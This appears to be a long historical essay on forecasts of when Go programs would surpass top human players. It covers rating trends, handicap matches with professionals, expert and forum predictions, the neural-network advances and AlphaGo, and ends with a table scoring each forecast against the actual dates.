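Hiroshi Yamashita extended the trend in 2011 and got a date only four years away. The Chessprogramming wiki's page *Hiroshi Yamashita* lists him as the author of the Go program Aya and of YSS, a shogi program that won three gold medals. His forecast is known mainly through Miles Brundage, an AI policy researcher, who cited it in early 2016 to rebut the idea that all experts had thought the milestone was a decade away. Brundage wrote that Yamashita had predicted superhuman Go in four years and had missed by one year.

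It is unclear which ratings Yamashita used, or where he put the top human level, but the KGS ratings of the time lead to much the same answer. Going from 4 dan in early 2011 to 9 dan professional level in four years would require a gain of 1¼ stones a year. Zen had recently improved faster, gaining three grades in about two years, and the best programs had gained roughly two grades a year since 2006. Yamashita's date therefore allowed for progress to slow somewhat.

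Other people looked at the same ratings and gave later dates. In yoyoma's thread about the first 5-dan programs, one user called the bots' progress "stunning", said that 6 dan within the year would be no surprise, and guessed that better-than-human play was "maybe 10 years" away. A 6-dan program is three stones below a 9-dan professional, or perhaps four below the best player in the world, so the user was expecting one grade within months and then three or four more over nine or ten years. Each stone might be harder to gain near the top, but the user gave no reason for expecting such a slowdown.

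### One stone a year

The most careful study of the trend, *Algorithmic Progress in Six Domains* (Grace, 2013), collected data on how fast software improves in areas such as chess, Go and the factoring of large numbers. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute published it to learn how fast an AI might improve once its intelligence depended on better algorithms. Grace concluded that Go programs had gained about one stone a year for three decades, but did not forecast when they would beat the best humans.

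The figure draws on several kinds of data:

- In the Ing matches, the handicap at which programs could win fell by a bit under one stone a year, in jumps.
- Zen19, the slower of Zen's two KGS accounts, gained close to one dan a year after it began playing there.
- Sensei's Library, a wiki about Go, listed the dates when various programs reached their KGS grades, which also rose by around one stone a year.
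- For the years before programs played on KGS, Grace relied on estimates by Fotland and by Sensei's Library.

Grace also plotted the ratings of programs that entered KGS tournaments from 2005 on, though many entrants had no rating and the programs ran on whatever hardware their owners could get.

The early estimates are the least reliable, as Fotland warned, but they have little effect on the average over three decades. A program that was 5 dan in 2012 and had gained one stone a year would have been about 26 kyu in 1982. If the programs of 1982 were instead at the bottom of the scale, about 30 kyu, where people start when they have just learned the rules, the average gain would be 1.1 stones a year. If they were 20 kyu, it would be 0.8.

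A bigger worry is that the average covers very different periods. Programs barely improved between 2000 and 2006, then gained nine or ten grades in about five years. Someone who extrapolated from the first period would have concluded that programs would never catch up, while someone who used the second would have expected them to do so around 2014. One stone a year is a compromise between the two, and a sensible one for a forecaster who expects more breakthroughs and standstills but can't predict when.

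### How much of the gain came from hardware

Grace estimated that faster hardware accounted for around half of the progress in Go. According to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020), Grace took published estimates of how much a doubling of computing power improved play, and attributed all the improvement that Moore's law could not explain to software.

The estimates came from experiments in which a program got more and more playouts per move. One, by Petr Baudiš and Jean-loup Gailly, the amateur who had once given HandTalk 20 stones, used their program Pachi. Another, from 2008, compared MoGo with a much weaker program called FatMan. In both experiments a doubling was worth something like 100 Elo points, and the gain shrank as the doublings went on. To make the two programs in the 2008 experiment about equally strong at the start, the experimenters gave FatMan 1,024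 playouts a move and MoGo only 64. MoGo's better software was therefore worth four doublings, or about eight years of Moore's law. (This overstates the difference if each of MoGo's playouts took longer.)

Hardware probably accounts for less than half of the gain. At 100 points per doubling, faster processors alone add one KGS grade every four or five years, or about 0.22 stones a year, which is less than a quarter of the total yearly gain. But programmers also moved to larger machines, and according to Grace they tended to use better hardware for the more important competitions, so the true share may be between that and half.

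Grace recommended treating such estimates as optimistic, because people are more likely to notice and measure problems on which progress is fast. The warning matters for generalising from Go to other software, but much less for forecasting Go itself, where only the speed of progress in Go is relevant.

### The sum for 2012

In January 2012 Zen reached 5 dan in slow games on KGS. Few people were stronger by then. *Computers are very good at the game of Go* counted only 105 players of 6 dan or above among everyone who played a game rated by the American Go Association in 2011. By computer-go.info's conversion rules, Zen was four stones below a professional 9 dan and perhaps a little under five below the best players. A program improving by one stone a year would close the larger gap by about the beginning of 2017.

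The answer depends on the rate much more than on the exact size of the gap:

| Stones gained per year | Where the rate comes from | Date if the gap is 4 stones | Date if the gap is 5 stones |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1⅓ | Zen's four grades from 2009 to 2012 | 2015 | late 2015 |
| 1 | Grace's average | 2016 | 2017 |
| ½ | half of Grace's average | 2020 | 2022 |
| 0.22 | faster processors only | 2030 | 2035 |

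If Grace was right about hardware and software progress stopped, programs would gain half a stone a year, which would delay the date by four or five years. The date slips to 2035, the year David Levy often named, only if software stops improving, programmers never move to larger machines, and a doubling adds no more than 100 points.

Zen's rating could also be wrong. Some players put it at only 3 dan on the European scale, which would make the gap to the best players six or seven stones. The date would then be 2018 or 2019 at one stone a year, and between 2024 and 2026 at half a stone. All these dates are still earlier than those Levy and Hearn had calculated or guessed.

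The line also rests on the assumption that the last few stones at the top of the scale are no harder to gain than the earlier ones. Professionals differ from one another by only a stone or two, possibly because they are all close to the best possible play. If so, programs would have improved more slowly as they approached the same limit. The shrinking gains from each doubling in the experiments with Pachi and MoGo also suggest such a slowdown. But the small differences between professionals might only reflect a limit on what people can learn, which need not apply to programs.

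A third assumption, that small teams would keep writing the programs, made the date too late, if anything. Grace noted that most Go programs were written by one person, a pair or a university group, with Zen and Crazy Stone among those by individuals or pairs. Extrapolating from their ratings shows what teams of that size might achieve. As Brundage argued in 2016, a forecaster should have allowed for the chance that somebody would put far more people, data and hardware into the problem.

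This calculation can look more obvious in hindsight than it was at the time. Grace's report appeared only in 2013, and anyone extrapolating in 2012 would have had to choose between several rates, none of them clearly right. Still, Yamashita had done something similar a year earlier, and the ratings were public.

### A professional's view of the same trend

O Meien, a professional 9 dan from Taiwan who plays in Japan, watched two games in which programs took four stones against a top professional. The programs won one and lost the other. He then wrote a column for the magazine of the Information Processing Society of Japan, *見通せない向こう側になにかがありそう* ("There seems to be something on the far side we can't see"). O Meien (2013) agreed that programs had gained nearly one stone a year since adopting Monte Carlo methods, but he was surprised that the distance to the top had not shrunk in the past year.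 He was not sure that the current approach would ever let programs compete with professionals, and he could not yet imagine a professional losing.

His doubts about the rate were well founded. Araki (2017) writes in *囲碁に対する2つの情報工学的アプローチ* ("Two information-engineering approaches to Go") that programs hardly improved from about 2012 to 2015.

O, who called himself an outsider to computing, also suggested where further progress might come from. Programs kept only the win or loss from each playout and discarded the final score and arrangement of the stones. Programmers had found that counting only wins made programs much stronger than using the score, but O wondered whether this would remain true as programs improved. He also proposed combining several programs and letting each handle the positions it was best at, though a programmer he asked disliked the idea. Finally, he said that an approach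 nobody could yet imagine might suddenly appear.

The column also includes a forecast by analogy. A programmer whose shogi program had recently beaten professionals told O that computer Go was exactly where computer shogi had been ten years before. Shogi programmers had repeatedly got stuck and had always found a way forward. If Go followed the same schedule, programs would start beating professionals in about 2023. This is six or seven years later than the simple sum gives, but the analogy has the advantage over a straight line of including the time that shogi programmers spent stuck.

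### The show of hands in San Francisco

Computer scientists outside computer Go seem to have expected a much longer wait. On 15 and 16 June 2012, the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) marked the centenary of Alan Turing's birth with a meeting at the Palace Hotel in San Francisco. ACM (2012) reported an audience of over 1,000, including more than 30 winners of the association's Turing Award, the most prestigious prize in computer science. The computer scientist Ed Lazowska told Communications of the ACM that the audience was a "Who's Who" of the field.

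During one of the panel discussions, somebody asked Ken Thompson when computers would master Go. Thompson, a pioneer of computer chess, had won the Turing Award for his part in creating Unix. He began by recalling a world computer chess championship around 1980, where the participants were asked whether and when a computer would beat the world chess champion. Everyone but him had been far too optimistic. He then gave a very pessimistic opinion about Go.

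The story is a poor argument for pessimism, because Thompson's own forecast for chess was 2011, 14 years after Deep Blue beat Kasparov in 1997. Anyone at the championship who named 1984, then about four years away, was slightly closer, at 13 years too early.

The moderator next asked the audience for a show of hands, three years and nine months before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol. He started at about 90 years and went down in steps of ten. Some people raised their hands at 50 years, and a fair number at ten. When he asked who thought it would take less than ten years, one person spoke up, and the room laughed.

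A later account of the vote, circulated online, said the Turing Award winners scored 0 out of 33 and correctly described such a score as worse than guessing. If 33 people each chose one of ten answers at random, about three would be expected to pick "less than ten years", and the chance that none would is only about 3%. But the comparison assumes that all 33 winners voted, and nobody recorded who voted for what. Even the number of winners is doubtful, since Communications of the ACM counted 32. They made up about 3% of the audience, so most of the raised hands probably belonged to other people. Many in the audience never raised a hand, either because they expected more than 90 years or because they did not want to guess in public.

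The question was also ambiguous, because "ninety years" could mean "within the next 90 years" or "about 90 years from now". On the first reading, everyone who expected a win within 50 years should already have had a hand up at 90, so the new hands at 50 suggest that at least some people used the second. Someone who expected a win in eight years could then have voted for "about ten" and lowered their hand when the moderator asked for less than ten, assuming he meant much sooner. The real forecasts of some people who voted for ten years may therefore have been quite good.

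The way the moderator ran the vote probably also pushed the answers toward later dates. The audience had just heard an eminent colleague mock optimists, and the first number they heard was 90. As the moderator counted down, anyone who was unsure had to let one number after another pass, in front of a thousand colleagues, to vote for an early date. The laughter at the end suggests that such a vote risked ridicule.

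After these corrections, the result is weaker than "0 out of 33" but still of some interest. The one person who publicly chose less than ten years was not a Turing Award winner, so apparently no winner was willing to defend that answer aloud. The people in the room were also, as a group, clearly more pessimistic than the KGS ratings warranted. Probably few of them followed those ratings, and Thompson's expertise was in chess.

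The person whose forecast was right didn't mention the ratings either. When asked for a reason, the speaker cited progress in areas such as the analysis of facial expressions and said that Go was a human problem as well as a logical one. The moderator replied, "Spoken like a true poker player." The speaker apparently meant that a computer could learn to read its opponent, which no Go program needed to do. Image recognition did matter, though, because the neural networks developed for it also worked well for analyzing Go positions.

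## Matches with professionals and forecasts of another decade, 2012 to 2015

The program Zen beat Masaki Takemiya twice on 17 March 2012, three months before the audience in San Francisco laughed at the idea of a win within ten years. Takemiya, a professional 9 dan who had held major Japanese titles, gave Zen a handicap of four or five stones. According to the British Go Association, he said afterwards, "I had no idea that computer go had come this far."

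Games like these became an annual event in 2013. Every March the University of Electro-Communications in Tokyo held the UEC Cup, a tournament for Go programs. The two finalists then each played a 9 dan professional with a handicap in the Densei-sen. In its plan for the 2015 match, the University of Electro-Communications (2014) wrote that regular games with suitable handicaps would give it a consistent way to track the programs' progress.

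| Date | Professional | Program | Handicap stones | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17 March 2012 | Takemiya | Zen | 5 | Zen won by 10 or 11 points |
| 17 March 2012 | Takemiya | Zen | 4 or 5 | Zen won by 19 or 20 points |
| 20 March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida | Zen | 4 | Ishida won |
| 20 March 2013 | Yoshio Ishida | Crazy Stone | 4 | Crazy Stone won by 2½ or 3 points |
| 21 March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda | Crazy Stone | 4 | Crazy Stone won by 2½ points |
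| 21 March 2014 | Norimoto Yoda | Zen | 4 | Yoda won |
| 17 March 2015 | Cho Chikun | DolBaram | 4 | DolBaram won |
| 17 March 2015 | Cho Chikun | Crazy Stone | 3 | Cho won |

The sources disagree on two details. Computer-go.info and the British Go Association report that Zen took four stones in the second game against Takemiya, while the university's list gives five stones for both games. Power (2015), in *The Power Report*, names Zen as the loser of the three-stone game against Cho. But *Densei matches*, a page of results and game records, lists Crazy Stone, and Zen had been eliminated from that year's UEC Cup in the quarter-finals.

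Under Wedd's rules, beating a 9 dan with four stones counts as a 5½ dan performance. A program may have done this against Takemiya in 2012, and programs did it in 2013, 2014 and 2015. The one attempt with three stones failed, so this table alone shows no progress over those three years.

### Four stones, year after year

Ishida, nicknamed "the Computer" for his exact counting and endgame play, was 64 when he lost to Crazy Stone in 2013. After the game he rated the program as strong as a Japanese amateur 6 dan, according to *History of Topics 2013* (2013), a news page of the Nihon Ki-in, the Japanese professional association. A Japanese newspaper reported that professional level was still far off, though it is unclear whether this was Ishida's view or the reporter's. Another leading professional, Shinji Takao, wrote on his blog that Crazy Stone had been safely ahead for most of the game, and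 picked out one move that he thought a human would not have considered.

Outside the Go world, Wei took the result to mean, in *Notch one more for computers*, that computers had overtaken humans in yet another field. Wei quoted a New Yorker article in which Ishida called the program "genius", but did not mention the four-stone handicap. John Fairbairn complained in *The Electronic Holy War*, a thread on the forum Life in 19x19, that the New Yorker's writer had thought four stones was a small handicap. Fairbairn had once doubted the programs' ratings, but he now called the machines' progress "unstoppable".

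Crazy Stone beat Yoda more easily than the score suggests. According to the game record *Densei-sen, Chofu, Japan 2014*, it was ten points ahead on the board with only three small endgame moves left. It then lost seven points by playing inside its own territory, where each extra stone loses a point under Japanese rules. The program counted only wins, not margins, so the lost points didn't affect its choice of moves once it was winning nearly every playout. Zen lost its game through mistakes in a close endgame. Martin Müller (2015) estimated in the blog *Martin's Computer Go Adventures* that Zen would have lost by about a point and a half if it had not resigned.

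These results probably overstate the programs' strength. Each player had only 30 minutes, followed by 30 seconds a move, and Zen's ratings on KGS suggest that fast games gave a program an advantage of about one grade. (Computer-go.info gives three hours each for the Takemiya games, which seems too long for two games in a day.) The British Go Association also doubted how seriously professionals took exhibition games. Professionals had some reason to try in the Densei-sen, at least by 2015, when the professional received 300,000 yen for playing and could double it by winning both games.

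The professionals' ages matter more, because Takemiya was 61 and Cho was 58, and neither was still among the best players in the world. Professional grades do not fall with age, so a 9 dan of 60 counts the same under Wedd's rules as a 9 dan of 25. In November 2015 DolBaram played Lian Xiao, a 21-year-old Chinese professional 7 dan, in a match where the handicap changed by a stone after each game. According to computer-go.info, DolBaram lost with four and five stones and won with six. By Wedd's rules, that puts it at 3 or 4 dan, about two grades below its result against Cho eight months earlier. Three games are a small sample, but they suggest that the gap to the best active players was closer to six stones than four.

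Other games from 2015 also show little sign of progress. In Hakodate on 31 May, Zen took a three-stone handicap against Miori Shimosaka, a professional 2 dan, and lost. Each side had an hour. The Japanese Society for Artificial Intelligence (2015) wrote on its poster for the event that shogi programs were already a match for professionals, but that Go programs were only at amateur 5 or 6 dan because Go was so much harder. In Taiwan that autumn, three professionals gave Zen four stones, a program called Aya five, and a new Taiwanese program, CGI, six. The programs won four of the nine games. One of the professionals, Chou Chun-hsun, beat Zen at the same four-stone handicap he had given it when he lost to it in June 2012.

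By the summer of 2015, no professional had lost an official game while giving a program three stones, as far as the people who followed these matches knew. Zen won a three-stone game in June 2013 against Takuto Ooomote, who seems to have been a strong amateur. The British Go Association calls him "another top professional", but computer-go.info lists him only as a 9 dan on Tygem, an online server with easier grades than KGS.

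### An even match with a strong amateur

Results in games without a handicap were similar. In the autumn of 2014, Crazy Stone played a best-of-five match on KGS against Franz-Josef Dickhut, an amateur 6 dan who had won the German championship eleven times. Each side had an hour plus overtime. Crazy Stone won the first game by 1½ points, and Dickhut won the next three. Dickhut and most observers had expected him to win the match. Even so, the British Go Association took the first game as clear proof that the top programs had reached top amateur level.

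Zen got the same result in October 2015, including a 1½-point win in the first game. Together, the two programs won two of eight games. A 25% winning rate corresponds to a gap of about 190 Elo points, or a little under one KGS grade, so they were playing at about 5 dan. This fits the handicap games against the older professionals quite well, and Zen had already reached 5 dan in slow games in January 2012.

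Dickhut lost only the first game of each match, but this is weak evidence that he needed one game to find each program's weaknesses. In any 3–1 match, the loser's one win has to come in one of the first three games. If the games were independent, it would come in the first game of both matches one time in nine.

### "I think maybe ten years"

After the match with Yoda, Alan Levinovitz, a journalist writing for Wired, asked Rémi Coulom when a machine would win without a handicap. "I think maybe ten years," Coulom said. "But I do not like to make predictions." The article came out on 12 May 2014, and the blog post *The Mystery of Go* (2014) reprints these passages. Levinovitz thought the caveat was wise, since Feng-hsiung Hsu had also predicted ten years in 2007, and wrote that even with Monte Carlo methods, another ten years might prove too optimistic.

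Coulom gave no calculation for his estimate of ten years. Programs were 3½ stones short of an ordinary 9 dan and perhaps 4½ short of the best players, so they would have to gain about 0.4 stones a year. That is less than half of Grace's long-run average of one stone a year, but programs had gained little or nothing against professionals in the previous two years. Ten years was a sensible guess for someone who expected the existing methods to keep improving.

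Levinovitz thought it might take longer, partly because of the lack of progress over the past year. His other reason came from Michael Harré, a cognitive scientist at the University of Sydney, who had studied how easily one could predict a player's next move from the stones around it. Moves became steadily more predictable as players got stronger, then less predictable close to professional level. Harré's best guess was that professionals were taking the rest of the board into account in some new way. Levinovitz suggested that programs might stop improving at the same point, and might need another breakthrough on the scale of Monte Carlo tree search to continue.

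This evidence is weaker than it seems. Users of Life in 19x19 looked up the paper and discussed it in yoyoma's thread *Man vs Machine article in wired* (2014). Harré and his colleagues had studied only the 7 by 7 corners of the board, where players often follow standard sequences called joseki. The result may show little more than that amateurs learn these sequences and professionals learn when to depart from them. A Monte Carlo program plays every game out on the whole board, so it has no particular reason to stall where people switch from following joseki to breaking it.

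The same thread contains a better argument for a long wait. When someone asked how to explain four stones to people who don't play Go, a Dutch 4 dan, HermanHiddema, compared each stone to a 15-minute head start in a marathon, so four stones gave the best programs an hour. He added that cutting a marathon time from six hours to five is easier than from four to three, and that getting near two hours is much harder still. Another user thought amateurs underestimated the last four stones because they had gained their own earlier stones with some hard study. Both were describing how people improve, whereas programs had stalled for years and then jumped.

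Coulom's estimate became firmer when other people repeated it. Big Think reported that "experts predict" computer dominance in Go was at least ten years away, mostly because the moves of top professionals are so unpredictable. This presented one programmer's reluctant "maybe" as a consensus and his estimate as a minimum. Levinovitz's own comment partly justifies "at least", but he had also written that programmers were almost unanimous that computers would win eventually. The sceptics he described were Go players, including Will Lockhart, who directed a documentary about the game and called it an open question whether programs would ever win.

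Some specialists avoided giving a date. Schaeffer and colleagues wrote in July 2014 that progress had slowed in the past few years, but that researchers were still optimistic. They believed that programs would eventually play as well as the best humans if programmers kept refining them, "enhancing the power of randomness with a dash of knowledge". Programs did reach that level, but without a date the forecast could hardly have been wrong. It was also based on the assumption that the next gains would come from the kind of program they were already writing.

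The philosopher Nick Bostrom noted in *Superintelligence* (2014) that Zen had reached 6 dan in fast games and that Go programs had been gaining about one dan a year. He wrote that at that rate they might beat the world champion in about a decade.

Bostrom's estimate of a decade is hard to derive from those numbers. A 6-dan program was three or four stones weaker than the champion, so at one stone a year it would need three or four years to catch up. Bostrom may have counted each professional grade as a full stone. That would make ten steps from amateur 6 dan to the top, with one to amateur 7 dan and nine more from professional 1 dan to 9 dan. But professional grades are only about a third of a stone apart. If he made this mistake, it accounts for most of the six or seven years between his date and the one his own rate implies. He may also have allowed for progress to slow, or thought that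 Zen's rating in fast games was too high.

### The forum poll of 2015

On 25 June 2015 a 6-kyu player on Life in 19x19 started a poll, phillip1882 (2015), in *when do you think computers 9 dan?*, which drew 21 votes:

| Answer | Votes | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | 3 | 14% |
| 2025 | 8 | 38% |
| 2030 | 6 | 29% |
| 2035 or later | 4 | 19% |

The median vote in the poll was for 2025, by the narrowest margin possible. The poll closed on 3 October 2015, two days before AlphaGo played the first of its five games against Fan Hui. The earliest option was 2020, so nobody could have voted for 2015 or 2016.

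The question did not specify which kind of 9 dan. Someone replied that it depended on the server. yoyoma suggested that a program rated 6 dan on KGS might already be 9 dan on Tygem, but another user pointed out that Crazy Stone had lost an even game that March to an amateur rated 7 dan on Tygem. Most people who explained their votes seem to have meant a professional 9 dan.

Hyperpape picked 2030, partly because he was impressed by what he thought was a program's recent win over Cho Chikun with three stones. When yoyoma pointed out that the program, Crazy Stone, had lost that game, hyperpape agreed but did not say whether this changed his forecast. He had already said he was not confident in it, because slow progress could push the date past 2035 and a breakthrough could bring it forward.

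Another user, Pippen, gave a range of 2030 to 2100, depending on whether there was a breakthrough soon. Even without one, Pippen expected computers to win eventually by running something like a trillion playouts a second. According to the New Yorker article, Crazy Stone ran about 360 million playouts over its 142 moves against Ishida, or about 2.5 million a move. If it took 25 seconds a move, that was about 100,000 a second. A trillion is ten million times as many, or about 23 doublings, which at two years each would take until around 2060, rather than 2100. If every doubling added 100 Elo points, the program would gain ten stones by then, about twice what it needed, so the gap would close in the mid-2030s.

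That rate was unlikely to hold, however. One poster argued that Monte Carlo programs were at or near the point of diminishing returns, where more computing power would probably not help much. Figures for Zen support this view. Shi-Jim Yen and colleagues (2016) write in *電腦圍棋四十年* ("Forty years of computer Go") that the commercial version needed only 1,000 playouts to play at shodan level and 10,000 to come close to 4 or 5 dan, because its author had put so much Go knowledge into the playouts. That is three or four grades for a tenfold increase. The tournament version, which ran on four PCs with 30 cores between them, must have managed far more than 10,000 playouts a move, yet it was only 5 or 6 dan.

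The same poster gave the best answer in the thread, that the date was unpredictable because the big gains had come from new approaches. The poster thought the next jump might come from neural networks, alone or combined with Monte Carlo tree search. A network could quickly produce a short list of candidate moves, and the search could choose between them. The first networks had only learned to predict experts' moves, and additional training of some other kind might work better. This was close to what DeepMind was doing at the time, but the poster concluded that it was "simply too early to tell".

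### Networks that predicted experts' moves

The networks came from two papers published in December 2014. Both used convolutional networks, a kind of neural network that had become very good at recognising objects in photographs. Such a network takes in the board as a grid and passes it through a series of layers. Each layer applies the same small pattern detectors at every point, so the network doesn't have to learn a shape again for each part of the board. This suits Go because shifting a group of stones one line to the left usually shifts the best reply by the same amount, except near the edges.

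The network's early layers respond to small shapes, and each later layer combines the results from neighbouring points. After a dozen layers, the output for a point can depend on stones a dozen lines away. The network finally gives every legal move a probability. To train it, researchers feed it positions from experts' games and adjust its weights to make the expert's move more probable.

The idea was not new. Chessprogramming wiki's *Go* (2018) lists convolutional networks for Go from 1994, 2002, 2003 and 2008. The networks of 2014 were much deeper, and they were the first to play well on their own:

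| | Layers | Wins against GNU Go |
|---|---|---|
| Christopher Clark and Amos Storkey | 8 | 86% |
| Chris Maddison, Aja Huang, Ilya Sutskever and David Silver | 12 | 97% |

Neither network did any search. It looked at the position once and played the move it thought an expert was most likely to choose.

GNU Go was a weak opponent by 2014, at best about 5 or 6 kyu on KGS. The larger network's 97% winning rate against it is worth about 600 Elo points, or two and a half grades, which would make the network about 3 kyu. Maddison and his colleagues also reported that it matched a state-of-the-art Monte Carlo program that simulated a million positions per move. A playout on the full board passes through a few hundred positions, so a million positions is probably only several thousand playouts. Crazy Stone had averaged 2.5 million playouts against Ishida.

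So the networks were much weaker than Zen or Crazy Stone. They mattered because a Monte Carlo program needs good guesses about which moves to examine first, and the networks provided much better ones than any earlier method. According to Yen and colleagues, they raised the share of experts' moves that a program could predict from 45% to 55%.

Better guesses had already made one program stronger. Yen and his co-authors report that Crazy Stone's winning rate against GNU Go rose from 38% to 68% when Coulom had it learn patterns from human games, and to 90% when he also used the patterns to limit which moves the search considered. The total gain is about 470 Elo points, or two grades. A forecaster who knew this in December 2014 could reasonably have expected the new networks to add a few stones, which was most of the remaining gap, once somebody combined them with a strong search program.

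Facebook researchers Yuandong Tian and Yan Zhu tried the combination in 2015 with a program called DarkForest. They trained its network to predict the next few moves instead of just one. They published a first version of their paper in November. By the final version, in early 2016, the network held a 3-dan grade on KGS without search. With Monte Carlo tree search added, it reached 5 dan, about level with Zen and Crazy Stone, which individuals or small teams had been improving for most of a decade. DarkForest came second to Zen in the UEC Cup of March 2016, then lost to the 9-dan professional Koichi Kobayashi despite a three-stone handicap. Zen beat him with the same handicap.

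### Who changed their minds

The papers impressed people who worked on Go programs, but hardly anyone seems to have published an earlier forecast because of them. Hiroshi Yamashita, who in 2011 had given 2015 as his forecast, told the computer-go mailing list about Clark and Storkey's paper within days. Müller, who had written the cautious article of July 2014 with Schaeffer and Kishimoto, wrote on his blog on 19 December that the progress in move prediction was "very promising" for Monte Carlo programs, and reminded readers that the network did no search. He didn't say how much sooner he now expected programs to catch up.

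MIT Technology Review was bolder, predicting in a 15 December headline that neural networks "look set to thrash" the best human players. The forecast was right, and the headline clearly implied that this would happen soon, but it gave no year.

In 2013, O Meien, a professional 9 dan, could not yet imagine a professional losing to a program. According to Yen and colleagues, the chairman of the software company Trend Micro invited him in 2014 to join a team with the company's engineers and a Taiwanese university to study convolutional networks for Go. O joined, and the team's program, GoTrend, did fairly well at the UEC Cup in 2015. His decision to join shows that he thought the approach was worth his time, but not that he expected it to beat professionals soon.

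A few outsiders had come close to the right idea even earlier. In the comments on *The Mystery of Go* in May 2014, a reader asked whether anyone had tried deep neural networks with reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from the results of its own play. Someone replied that people had surely tried lots of buzzwords. The first reader explained that it was a specific method that had worked for other games, but did not expect it to match the best Go programs. Another commenter thought ten more years should be enough, but said this was hard to predict because so little money went into Go research.

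By the end of 2015, both Facebook and Google had teams working on Go. Coulom called Facebook's results "very spectacular" that December and expected a combination of networks and tree search to solve the problem eventually. Demis Hassabis, the head of Google's DeepMind, had hinted at a big surprise within months. Coulom expected a significant step but thought it unlikely that Google could beat the top players so quickly. AlphaGo had already beaten Fan Hui 5–0 in October, but DeepMind did not announce the result until 27 January 2016.

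## AlphaGo's results and the accuracy of the forecasts

AlphaGo played Fan Hui in London from 5 to 9 October 2015, with an hour for each side plus overtime. AlphaGo won the first game by 2½ points and the other four by resignation, according to Wikipedia's *AlphaGo versus Fan Hui*. The two also played five informal games at 30 seconds a move, and Fan won two of them.

Leading professionals who studied the games were not very impressed. Lee Sedol put the program at the top of the amateur level and thought he could give it a handicap of one or two stones. Ke Jie and Mi Yuting compared it to a candidate for a professional grade, while Shi Yue thought it was already of professional strength. Still, a program had beaten a professional in an even game on the full board, which was the event many of the forecasts were about.

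| Date | Opponent | AlphaGo's result | Main chips for its neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2015 | Fan Hui, professional 2 dan | won 5–0 | 176 GPUs |
| March 2016 | Lee Sedol, professional 9 dan | won 4–1 | 48 TPUs |
| May 2017 | Ke Jie, world number one | won 3–0 | 4 TPUs |

(GPUs are graphics processors, and TPUs are chips that Google designed for neural networks. The numbers come from Google DeepMind (2017).)

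Even after the news that AlphaGo had beaten Fan Hui, many specialists expected Lee Sedol to win. Jonathan Schaeffer told the journal Nature that he would bet on the human in March, though he thought a program could beat the best players "within a year or two". Scientific American's *Go Players React to Computer Defeat* reprinted his comments along with those of Hajin Lee, the secretary general of the International Go Federation, who gave each side a 50% chance. On the computer-go mailing list, in the discussion of the paper by Silver and colleagues, Petr Baudiš wrote that he would back Lee Sedol "any time" if Lee seriously researched the weaknesses of programs. The public did slightly better, as the forecasting sites Good Judgment Open and Metaculus gave AlphaGo a 65% and a 64% chance on the day before the first game.

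If Lee had judged the October version correctly, AlphaGo improved by about two stones in five months. Under Wedd's rules, a handicap of one or two stones counts as ½ or 1½ stones, and winning four games out of five corresponds to an advantage of about one more stone. The estimate is rough because it relies on a five-game match, but programs had gained only about one stone a year over the previous three decades.

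Ke Jie, who was 19 when he lost to AlphaGo in Wuzhen, had put his chances of winning at 60 to 70%, according to 吳 (2026) in *從擊敗棋王到攻克科學難題 DeepMind解密AI學習進化史* ("From beating a Go champion to solving scientific problems"). *AlphaGo's next move* (Hassabis and Silver, 2017) describes how he opened the first game with a corner move that professionals seldom played but AlphaGo often played. Hong Kong Free Press (2017) reported that DeepMind retired the program from competition after the match.

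### What AlphaGo added to tree search

AlphaGo kept Monte Carlo tree search and added two neural networks. The first, the policy network, proposes moves. DeepMind trained it on 30 million positions from KGS until it could predict the expert's move 57% of the time, and the search gave extra playouts to the moves it rated as likely. The second, the value network, estimates who will win from a given position, which programmers had failed to do with hand-written evaluation functions. To train it, DeepMind first improved a copy of the policy network by playing it against earlier versions of itself. This copy then played 30 million games, and the value network learned to predict the winner from one position in each. When DeepMind instead used every position from a smaller set of human games, the network memorised the results. During a game, AlphaGo scored each new position in the tree by averaging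 the value network's estimate with the result of a fast playout.

DeepMind also used far more hardware than earlier Go programmers, though the extra hardware mattered more in training than in play. The version that beat Fan Hui had 22 times as many GPUs as the single-machine version, yet it won only 77% of their games against each other, an advantage of just under one KGS grade. The single-machine version won 494 of 495 games against other programs, and 77% of its games against Crazy Stone when it gave Crazy Stone a four-stone handicap. Baudiš worked out from the paper that training the value network had taken 30 million games and 50 GPU-weeks, and thought that even a tenth of this would be a problem for an individual programmer. He was a little disappointed that DeepMind had not needed any really new kind of machine learning. Dean, who teaches reinforcement learning at Cornell, likewise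 describes AlphaGo's components as "fairly standard pieces" in *AlphaGo, Ten Years Later* (2026).

### Scoring the forecasts

In the table below, the actual year is 2009 for a shodan program, 2015 for a win over a professional and 2016 for a win over the best players. Readers who count only Ke Jie as the best can subtract a year from the errors in the last group. The errors are differences between calendar years, and "a few decades" and "many decades" both count as three decades. A forecast such as "within ten years" is a deadline, so an earlier win makes it correct.

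| Made | Who | Expertise | Event | Implied year | Actual year | Error in years |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undated | David Levy | chess player, founder of the Computer Olympiad | champion level | 2035 | 2016 | 19 late |
| 1997 | Piet Hut | astrophysicist, Go enthusiast | beating humans, probably the champion | 2097 | 2016 | 81 late |
| 1997 | Darren Cook's survey, median | mostly Go programmers | shodan | 2010 | 2009 | 1 late |
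| 1997 | Foresight Exchange | players trading with play money | champion | 60% chance before 2020 | 2016 | on the right side of 50% |
| 2001 | Martin Müller | Go programmer, amateur 6 dan | champion level | 2031 or later | 2016 | at least 15 late |
| 2007 | Feng-hsiung Hsu | co-designer of Deep Blue | champion level | by 2017 | 2016 | met, 1 to spare |
| 2007 | Don Dailey | ran the Computer Go Server | beating the best | 2037 | 2016 | 21 late |
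| 2008 | David Doshay | Go programmer | even games with professionals | by 2018 | 2015 | met, 3 to spare |
| 2008 | Bob Hearn, calculation | AI researcher | level of a professional 8 dan | 2040 | 2016 | 24 late |
| 2008 | Bob Hearn, intuition | AI researcher | the same | 2018 | 2016 | 2 late |
| 2009 | A reply to Hearn's poll | unknown | professional level | by 2029 | 2015 | met, 14 to spare |
| 2010 | John Tromp | computer scientist, European 2 dan | beating Tromp himself | by 2012 | 2012 | met |
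| 2011 | Hiroshi Yamashita | Go programmer | better than any human | 2015 | 2016 | 1 early |
| 2011 | A user of Life in 19x19 | Go player | better than any human | 2021 | 2016 | 5 late |
| 2012 | Audience at the Turing centenary | computer scientists | mastering Go | 2022 or later, with one exception | 2016 | at least 6 late |
| 2013 | A shogi programmer's analogy | shogi programmer | beating professionals | 2023 | 2015 | 8 late |
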